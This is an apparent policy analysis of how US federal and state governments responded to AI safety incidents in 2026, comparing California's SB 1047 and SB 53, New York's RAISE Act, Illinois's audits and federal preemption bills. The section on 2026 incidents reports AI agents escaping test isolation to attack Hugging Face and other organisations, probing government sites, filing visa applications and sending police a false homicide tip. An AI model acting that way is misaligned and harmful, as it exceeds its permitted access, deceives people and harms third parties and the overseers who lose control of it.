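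Critics and supporters of nuclear power were already organised when the Three Mile Island accident happened in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident strengthened the critics, but supporters could point out that the reactor's containment had held and that nobody had died. The federal regulator tightened its rules, and nuclear companies founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, by the end of 1979. Companies had reason to take its inspections seriously because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and because a regulator with real powers backed the institute.

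Birkland's account helps explain the earlier cases. The financial crisis harmed much of the country and discredited defenders of the old rules, at a time when a coalition had both proposals and the votes to pass them. Mass shootings are sudden and horrifying, but two organised coalitions offer opposite explanations for them, and legislators usually accept the one they already believe.

### The AI incidents of 2026

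In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking ability when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

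Other disclosures followed. On July 30, Anthropic said its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In September, OpenAI said its agents had probed American government websites. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. An official said the department had processed none of the applications and its systems were safe (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). An Anthropic model also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

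These incidents meet only part of Birkland's definition. They were sudden, and they suggested that more capable systems could do greater harm. But nobody died, and few voters lost anything. Such incidents may also stop seeming rare, and later disclosures will probably get less attention.

The public also learned about several of these incidents late. Anthropic told the State Department about the May visa application five months later. A company that discovers an incident first can investigate it, fix it and choose how to describe it before anyone else is involved. This head start gives the company some of the advantages of quiet politics. It also makes incident reporting an unusually important demand, because a law requiring prompt disclosure would give campaigners more events to cite when arguing for further laws.

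### The official response to December 2026

The table lists the main responses in the United States. Several entries come from news reports rather than government documents, and some dates are when the press reported an action.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) begins a probe of AI companies | Investigation |
| August 18 | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks | Voluntary commitment |
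| August 31 | Anthropic says it paused some tests and riskier training | Voluntary commitment |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | Investigation |
| By September 25 | OpenAI pauses training and other work on its most capable models | Voluntary commitment |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary commitment |
| October 4 | President Trump creates a "Super Intelligence Force" to recommend policy | Statement |
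| October 9 | The press reports that the force has told AI companies to disclose and fix incidents | Statement |
| Mid-October | The FTC sends subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation |
| Mid-October | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI | Lawsuit under existing law |
| November | House members from both parties form an AI safety caucus | Statement |
| November | Representative Lori Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act | Statement |

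None of these responses is a new federal law. The investigations and the lawsuit have legal force, but they rely on powers that the agencies and states had before July.

The White House Accord is the most prominent voluntary commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, according to press reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Trump called the commitments "morally binding". In practice, this means no court can enforce them. The Accord somewhat resembles the nuclear industry's inspection body, since a disaster at one AI company could harm the others' reputations. But no federal agency has powers over AI developers comparable to the nuclear regulator's, so an AI company would risk much less by ignoring its auditor than a nuclear operator would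 by ignoring its inspectors.

The demand for incident reports looks more like regulation, because the task force described reporting as a national security obligation. But Aydogan notes that the statement did not mention penalties or enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as the task force's first "action", with quotation marks around the word. Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, cited the visa incident in an interview on October 17, eight days after the announcement. According to MeriTalk's account of the interview, the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that reporting was not yet a binding duty.

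The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due around February 1, 2027. They could result in a reporting rule, a bill or nothing. Clayton said companies are responsible when their products hack someone, and that the government must make sure the Accord's commitments lead to action. Both remarks suggest that the administration now speaks more favorably of oversight, although it still opposes slowing AI development.

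*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in mid-September that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. This could fit the finding that shocks increase the number of bills, but members had already been introducing many AI bills for years. Determining whether the incidents caused an increase would require monthly counts from before and after July.

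### Responses that began before the attack

A response that comes after an incident may have other causes, and the FTC probe is the clearest example. Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so neither that disclosure nor the Accord can have started it. The probe became public on September 30, one day after the companies signed the Accord, as Ruberry (2026) pointed out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. That timing could make it look as if the government had lost patience with voluntary promises.

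The incidents probably changed what the FTC was looking for. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the subpoenas ask for documents on safety incidents and safeguards as well as privacy policies. Engadget reports that they also ask for marketing materials. Privacy and marketing are ordinary subjects for a consumer protection agency, so officials may have added the incidents to an inquiry already under way.

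The Accord also built on earlier promises. AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023. In September 2026, before the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. The idea of outside checks did not come from the incidents, though they probably gave the president a reason to hold the meeting and may have persuaded more companies to sign.

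Company pauses are the most plausible direct responses to the incidents, since they came within weeks and were partly meant to prevent more of them. But OpenAI also had another reason for caution, having said in early August that it could not rule out its next model reaching the highest danger level on the company's scale for hacking ability. The pauses were also easy to reverse, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28.

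State legislation is harder to attribute to the incidents. For example, California's SB 813 and AB 1405 date from early 2025, before the incidents happened. The FRONTIER Act was reworked after the incidents, but also after an election that gave Trahan's party control of the next Congress, and either could explain her new position.

Nearly all of these responses required no opponent's consent. A company can pause its own training, a senator can open an inquiry, and an agency can send subpoenas. The incidents may therefore have raised the pressure on everyone but produced visible results only where there were few veto players.

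### How the record compares

By early December 2026, the response to the AI incidents fitted neither the gun laws nor Dodd-Frank. It resembled the gun pattern in one way, since Congress had many bills and no new federal safety law. But the most striking result in the gun study was that the governing party loosened the rules. After the AI incidents, an administration that favoured light regulation asked companies for more disclosure, and Congress did not use the attack to pass a law overriding state rules.

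Opponents of regulation could still benefit. They can now cite the Accord as evidence that a statute is unnecessary, much as British ministers can cite their AI institute. The task force could also recommend a federal reporting rule that overrides stricter state rules. If Congress enacted that rule with few duties attached, the gun comparison would be much stronger.

It is too early to rule out a delayed law like Dodd-Frank. Five months after Lehman failed, Congress had spent heavily to rescue the banks but had passed no major new rules for them. The Obama administration published its full plan four months later. An AI law that took as long as Dodd-Frank would arrive in May 2028.

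The size of the shock is a better reason to doubt that Congress will pass an AI equivalent of Dodd-Frank. Millions of people lost their jobs in the financial crisis, while the AI incidents have mostly embarrassed companies and government offices and wasted some of their time. In a poll reported by CBS News, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Like the polls on guardrails, these figures measure support rather than how highly people rank the issue against others.

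The oil spill law may be the closest precedent for what supporters hope to achieve. Congress had long disputed preemption, but it had an organised coalition and a text to work from, and a visible disaster helped to end the deadlock. The reworked FRONTIER Act would similarly leave stricter state laws in force, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. But AI has not yet had a disaster comparable to the Exxon Valdez spill, and Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes by the start of December.

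## What concessions won in the American states

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California and New York had already enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and Illinois legislators had passed a similar bill. But the laws in California and New York do less than their supporters first asked for, and another such bill failed in Utah. Comparing the bills helps show which demands survived opposition.

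### California's first attempt

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

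CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists other duties in the final text, including a yearly independent audit and a statement of compliance to the attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model. A new state board would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

According to Kohler and Klaus (2024) in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, opponents said the bill rested on alarmist fantasies, intruded on national security and threatened the open models that small developers build on. Supporters answered that most developers had already promised, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to test their models. Kohler and Klaus add that negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care. They say the bill's larger change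 would have been to let California sue a company for refusing to test a model, even if no one had yet been hurt.

The industry was already divided. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator criticized the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it. Several prominent California Democrats also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Their opposition probably made it easier for a Democratic governor to veto the bill.

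Wiener made his main concessions in August 2024. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that he removed a proposed state division for frontier models and the penalty for perjury. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal, and said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company still objected to letting the state set binding rules for auditors and letting the attorney general seek court orders before any harm occurred. It also objected to the customer checks, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower rules that it thought people could abuse.

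Other critics did not change their position at all. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

The Senate had passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. After the amendments, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, so Senate opposition grew even though the bill was weaker. The concessions may still have helped, because opponents did much of their organising over the summer and the original text might have lost even more votes.

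Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of their use. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

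### What Wiener gave up for SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts how the state should regulate frontier models. While they worked, Wiener introduced a short bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025. After the experts published their report in June, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a safety bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

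The law requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. However, the law sets no standard for the plan, so a developer only has to explain how it assesses and reduces the risks.

*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the changes Wiener made between July and September to meet opponents' objections. He dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030. He raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He removed whistleblower protections for contractors and barred local governments from regulating frontier models. He also let developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of models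 that only they use, instead of publishing those assessments.

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53 does. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, its developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which its main duties apply. The two fines punish different things, though, because SB 53 mainly penalises a company that fails to publish, report or follow its own plan. Someone injured by a model could still sue under ordinary law.

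In a less noticed change that now looks important, Wiener narrowed some kinds of "critical safety incident" to those that cause harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it as a loss of control. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it excludes deception that a test was designed to bring out and requires evidence of materially greater catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Newsom asked for advice on extending the reporting duty to more loss-of-control events, which suggests that he also saw a gap.

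The changes shifted some positions. Anthropic had given SB 1047 lukewarm approval but fully supported SB 53, and it was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. The Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047, opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. OpenAI had also publicly opposed SB 1047. After Newsom signed SB 53, the company cautiously welcomed it, calling it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if implemented correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

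Anthropic had good reason to support SB 53, which resolved at least four of the five complaints in its 2024 letter. The bill dropped the mandatory audits and customer checks, extended the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days, and gave whistleblower protection to fewer people.

The concessions changed the outcome much more than the votes. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. The Senate vote was almost the same as for SB 1047, but SB 53 received 11 more votes in the Assembly. Overriding a veto takes 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, so SB 1047 was six votes short in the Assembly, while SB 53 had enough in both chambers. But California's legislators have not overridden a governor in more than 40 years, so in practice Newsom decided whether each bill became law.

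The objection in Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 does not explain why he signed SB 53, which also defines frontier models by computing power. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with high revenue, so it is even less likely than SB 1047 to cover a small but dangerous model. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this argument against SB 53 before he signed it, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek and a warning in the experts' report about thresholds based on company size.

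Newsom seems more likely to have wanted lighter duties and a law he could present as his own. In the announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office credits the report he had commissioned and promises both safety and a thriving industry. It also blames the federal government for failing to pass a law, an argument that was more useful to a Democratic governor in 2025 than under President Biden.

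### New York and Illinois

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Super PACs funded by the AI industry later spent heavily to defeat one of its sponsors, Alex Bores. The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to change it in the next session, a common arrangement in New York called a chapter amendment.

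This arrangement gives a New York governor more influence than a choice between signing and vetoing would. In 2024 Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as it stood, and he could shape a replacement only by starting again. Hochul could get a narrower law without losing a year. Supporters also benefit, since they keep part of the bill instead of risking a veto, but the law companies have to follow differs from the text legislators debated and passed.

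The amendments brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. According to CSIS, they adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and dropped the outside evaluations and whistleblower protections in earlier versions. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. But Hochul did get a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which gave the state some enforcement capacity. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

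New York did keep a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers there have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators had approved the bill before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't be why they kept the audits.

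The table compares the main duties in the three laws with those in SB 1047. In all three laws, the reporting deadline falls to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
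| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Some employees | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor | Every year | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Consider loss of control as a risk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to shut a model down fully | Yes | No | No | No |
| Check customers who rent computing power | Yes | No | No | No |

The later laws list one risk that SB 1047 did not, loss of control of a model. SB 53 added it, and New York and Illinois followed. Listing another risk puts little burden on a company when the law lets the company decide how to manage that risk, which may be why this addition survived.

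It is hard to know how many developers these laws cover. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. Anthropic, which has no model in that count, wrote about SB 53 as though the law would apply to it.

The laws also contradict Leicht's forecast in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*. Leicht expected opponents of later bills to be able to quote Newsom's criticism, which would make computing thresholds a political liability. Opponents of SB 53 did criticise its reliance on company size, but California and New York both kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and sponsors in Utah and Congress used the same number. Leicht may have been right that thresholds are easy to attack, but legislators had no better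 way to identify the largest developers, and the companies the threshold exempted had less reason to complain.

### Voluntary audits in California

California legislators took up audits again in 2026 with two bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates official recognition for organisations that can assess AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 2029. It also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having a financial interest that could affect their judgement.

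OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bills, while technology trade associations opposed SB 813. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reports that the Senate had passed that bill 31 to 7. Fathom, an AI policy group, sponsored it. In the July version, a new state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and another for going well beyond it. The version Newsom signed on September 9 gives the work to an existing agency.

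Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the main incentive to hire one is that a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm from a model. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and lawyers are unsure what that means in practice. The original version of SB 813 offered much stronger protection from lawsuits, which would have given companies a clearer reason to take part but made it harder for victims to win compensation.

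Whether companies volunteer for an audit will depend on how much they expect it to save them. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit has an expected loss of $5 million a year. A $2 million audit is worth buying only if it cuts that loss by at least 40%. An audit that finds serious faults might also help the person suing, so companies with serious faults to hide have less reason to volunteer than others. This is the usual argument for making audits compulsory.

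By this time Anthropic was asking for compulsory testing, although in 2024 it had wanted to develop outside testing gradually before any law required it. The committee quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in June 2026 that regulators should be able to block unsafe frontier models, much as they can ground unsafe aircraft. The final version of SB 813 therefore requires less of developers than Anthropic, one of the largest, had publicly requested, although Anthropic could afford an audit more easily than a smaller rival.

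Newsom did sign a compulsory audit rule that month. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. The same legislature and governor therefore required audits for child safety but left them optional for catastrophic risk. The attention view predicts this, since worried parents are easier to mobilise than people who fear a catastrophe. As in Illinois, immature auditing methods did not stop legislators, though checking how a chatbot treats children may be easier than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

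On September 18, Newsom ordered the state to set up the new system sooner. He also asked for recommendations by mid-November on placing outside assessors inside frontier companies, independently checking the companies' safety plans and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two of these ideas had been among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed. They were still only subjects for study, and Newsom had less than four months left in office when he gave the order.

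### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed a different problem, discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that it was widely considered the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. The act required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess the systems regularly and tell people when software affected an important decision.

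Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but told legislators he had reservations and wanted them to improve it. Businesses kept opposing it, and the legislature postponed the law to June 2026. Opponents then challenged it in court. In May 2026 legislators replaced it with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices to the people affected, so the original duties never took effect.

Wiener made his concessions before the governor signed, while Colorado's legislators made theirs afterwards. The delay before the Colorado law's duties began gave opponents two years to seek changes to a law that companies had not yet paid to obey. If the duties had begun in 2024, some companies would have built compliance procedures and might have been less interested in repeal. But the law's broad wording may have made opposition likely whenever it took effect.

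Doug Fiefia's HB 286, a narrow bill in Utah, failed after a House committee approved it without dissent. It used the same thresholds as SB 53 and would have given large developers the same 15 days to report an incident. It would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

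On February 12, 2026, two months after Executive Order 14365 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but a bill can also die in its second chamber for unrelated reasons. Concessions work only on an opponent who would accept some version of a bill, and the White House had given no sign that it would.

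In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he will now join the chamber where his bill died. There is no evidence that AI was voters' main reason for choosing him, but the result suggests that defying the White House on this issue did not ruin his standing with Republican voters.

Connecticut's SB 5 became law in 2026 even though a trade group asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. In 2024 and 2025, the state Senate had passed broader AI bills that died in the House after Lamont objected. SB 5 requires much less of frontier developers than the California and New York laws do, mainly that they respect whistleblower protections. Once its supporters had a version that the governor would sign, they did not need the trade group's consent.

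### Testing three explanations

The simplest explanation, that a bill passes once its sponsor narrows the duties enough, fits only some states. It fits California and New York well, and it helps explain why Lamont signed SB 5. It does not explain Utah, where a bill similar to SB 53 died, or Illinois, where legislators kept the audits that California and New York had dropped. It also does not explain Colorado, where a broad law passed in 2024 and legislators narrowed it only later.

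Illinois may have made a concession over timing instead. Its audits start in 2028, which gives companies time to prepare and opponents time to seek changes. By 2026 the largest developers also had to publish safety plans for California, so requiring audits of those plans was a smaller step than it would have been in 2024. Both facts make the Illinois result less surprising, but they do not show that a similar delay would have saved the audits in New York.

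A second possible explanation is a split in the industry. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the 2026 audit bills, so legislators and the governor could support them without appearing hostile to AI companies. But the industry was already split over SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. In Utah, the decisive objection seems to have come from the White House, and support from one more company would probably not have overcome it. Lamont signed SB 5 over a trade group's protest, although other companies may have privately accepted the bill.

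This explanation is also hard to separate from the first one, because Wiener won Anthropic's full support partly by narrowing the duties. A better test would be a bill whose text stayed the same while a major company changed sides, but none of these cases includes one.

Governor Newsom's incentives best explain why he vetoed one of the two California bills and signed the other. Wiener sponsored both, and the Senate split in nearly the same way on each. Newsom's position changed further in 2026. He was about to leave office, had not ruled out running for president in 2028, and was attacking President Trump for failing to pass federal AI rules, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. That September he signed a bill to stop employers from relying only on software to fire people, over the Chamber of Commerce's opposition. He had vetoed an earlier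 bill on the same subject in 2025.

This explanation cannot account for Utah, where HB 286 never reached Governor Spencer Cox. It also fits Colorado poorly, since Polis signed a law he had doubts about and then supported changing it. Anyone who knows how a governor acted can find a reason it helped him, so a fair test needs an incentive that people could have observed before he acted.

Whether the governor belonged to the president's party may help explain the outcomes. The Democratic governors of California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut all signed AI laws after Trump returned to office, when criticising federal inaction was politically useful to them. California's governor, Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047 under a Democratic president. But Colorado's governor, Polis, is also a Democrat, and his state's law became weaker under Trump. With so few governors, the pattern could easily be due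 to chance.

These cases suggest that a concession helps when it wins over someone who can stop the bill. Wiener's 2024 amendments improved his relations with Anthropic but did not convince Newsom. The following year, Wiener based his bill on a report Newsom had commissioned. In Utah, Fiefia had a moderate bill and a friendly committee but still needed the support of the state Senate's leaders.

### Whether the laws do what the first proposals asked

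In California and Colorado, duties to disclose proved easier to keep in legislation than duties to prevent harm. California's SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban, so a developer can release a dangerous model without violating it, provided the developer publishes an honest report about the model and follows its own plan. Colorado similarly moved from preventing discrimination to telling people about the software.

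Disclosure can still change what companies do. Before SB 53, a developer could publish a safety plan and ignore it, but now the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does. Investors, customers and employees can also compare companies' plans. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition might lead companies to cut back on safety work and publish less about it.

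But in 2024 Anthropic had also warned that transparency alone might not be enough, because companies could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic wanted the law to add a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. SB 53 requires companies to follow the practices they announce but sets few demands on what those practices must be, so by Anthropic's 2024 standard it lacks an important part. The Illinois audits may help if auditors can judge whether a company's plan is good as well as whether the company followed it.

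California's experience gives some support to the argument that a weak law can lead to a stronger one. Within a year of signing SB 53, Newsom had signed the audit laws and ordered a study of stricter measures. Illinois adopted a similar law with audits. SB 53 gave legislators in other states a text to copy and showed that the large developers could accept it. Demand for regulation continued after SB 53 passed, contrary to what critics of compromise would have feared.

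The voluntary audits only partly replace what Wiener dropped, and other events may explain the renewed interest in stricter rules. Models became more capable, Anthropic changed its position, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. If supporters had refused to compromise in 2025, those events might have helped them pass a stronger bill in 2026. But they would have had no frontier safety law in the meantime, and they could not have known that such a chance would come.

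## Party control, campaign money and the fight over federal AI law

Congress can override state laws on frontier models. Since 2025, one coalition has tried to get it to do so, while the other has tried to write safety duties into federal law. Neither had succeeded by early December 2026. The November elections changed which party controls Congress but gave neither coalition enough votes to pass a law on its own.

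### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The bill moved through reconciliation, a budget procedure that prevents a filibuster, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The House passed it by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. This fits Culpepper's view that companies do best when few people are paying attention.

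The moratorium got far more attention in the Senate. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate there, then withdrew her support and moved to strike the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast reported. That margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so removing the moratorium would have required only four Republican votes if every Democrat supported removal.

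House leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose some federal broadband money.

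No court had ruled on a state AI law under this policy before Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, and the lawsuits may have hurried the legislators. But Colorado businesses and the governor had wanted changes since 2024, so legislators might have narrowed the act anyway. In Utah, a White House letter probably did more than any lawsuit to stop HB 286.

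In March 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if the commission has that power, an agency's reading of the law is easier to reverse than a statute, so the coalition for uniform rules still needed Congress.

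### The bargain in the House

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let them regulate how people use AI. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

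Safety groups mostly attacked the preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", and his group advertised against it in Trahan's home state. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of the Utah bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel that Keith covered.

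The six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
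| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Let a federally licensed verifier assess its safety measures continuously |

The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. No state frontier law includes this power.

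The bill is stricter than California's SB 53 in other ways too. It requires audits, and it treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. Its maximum fines are also much larger. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if the state treated it as a single violation.

But the July bill has no protections for whistleblowers, although the June draft had strong ones across the industry, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. An employee could be fired for using the bill's own channel to tell the government about a danger.

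The preemption clause became narrower but perhaps longer-lasting. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. That change won the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office's July summary gives no end date for the preemption, which would have expired after three years under the June draft. The summary also names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, although a court might reasonably decide that "new" obligations don't include those in laws already in force.

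Timing was another problem, because a new federal official would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers. If state laws lost force when the president signed the bill, developers might face neither state nor federal requirements for six months, or longer if the rules were late, as the EU's technical standards were. In a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked that state laws stay in force until their replacements were ready. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar position in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

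Despite its six sponsors, the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so someone will have to introduce it again.

### What floor preemption does to the bargain

On November 19, Trahan released an outline that changes the clause to floor preemption, so more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not yet released the full text.

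The change removes most of what the industry would have gained. Suppose a developer expects to spend $25 million a year on the strictest state rules once more states have acted, and would spend $15 million on the federal duties. Under the July clause, it would pay only for the federal duties and save $10 million. Under a floor, the strictest state rules would remain, so it would still pay about $25 million if the federal duties largely overlap with them. Removing the weaker state rules would save it little, because a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the weaker ones already.

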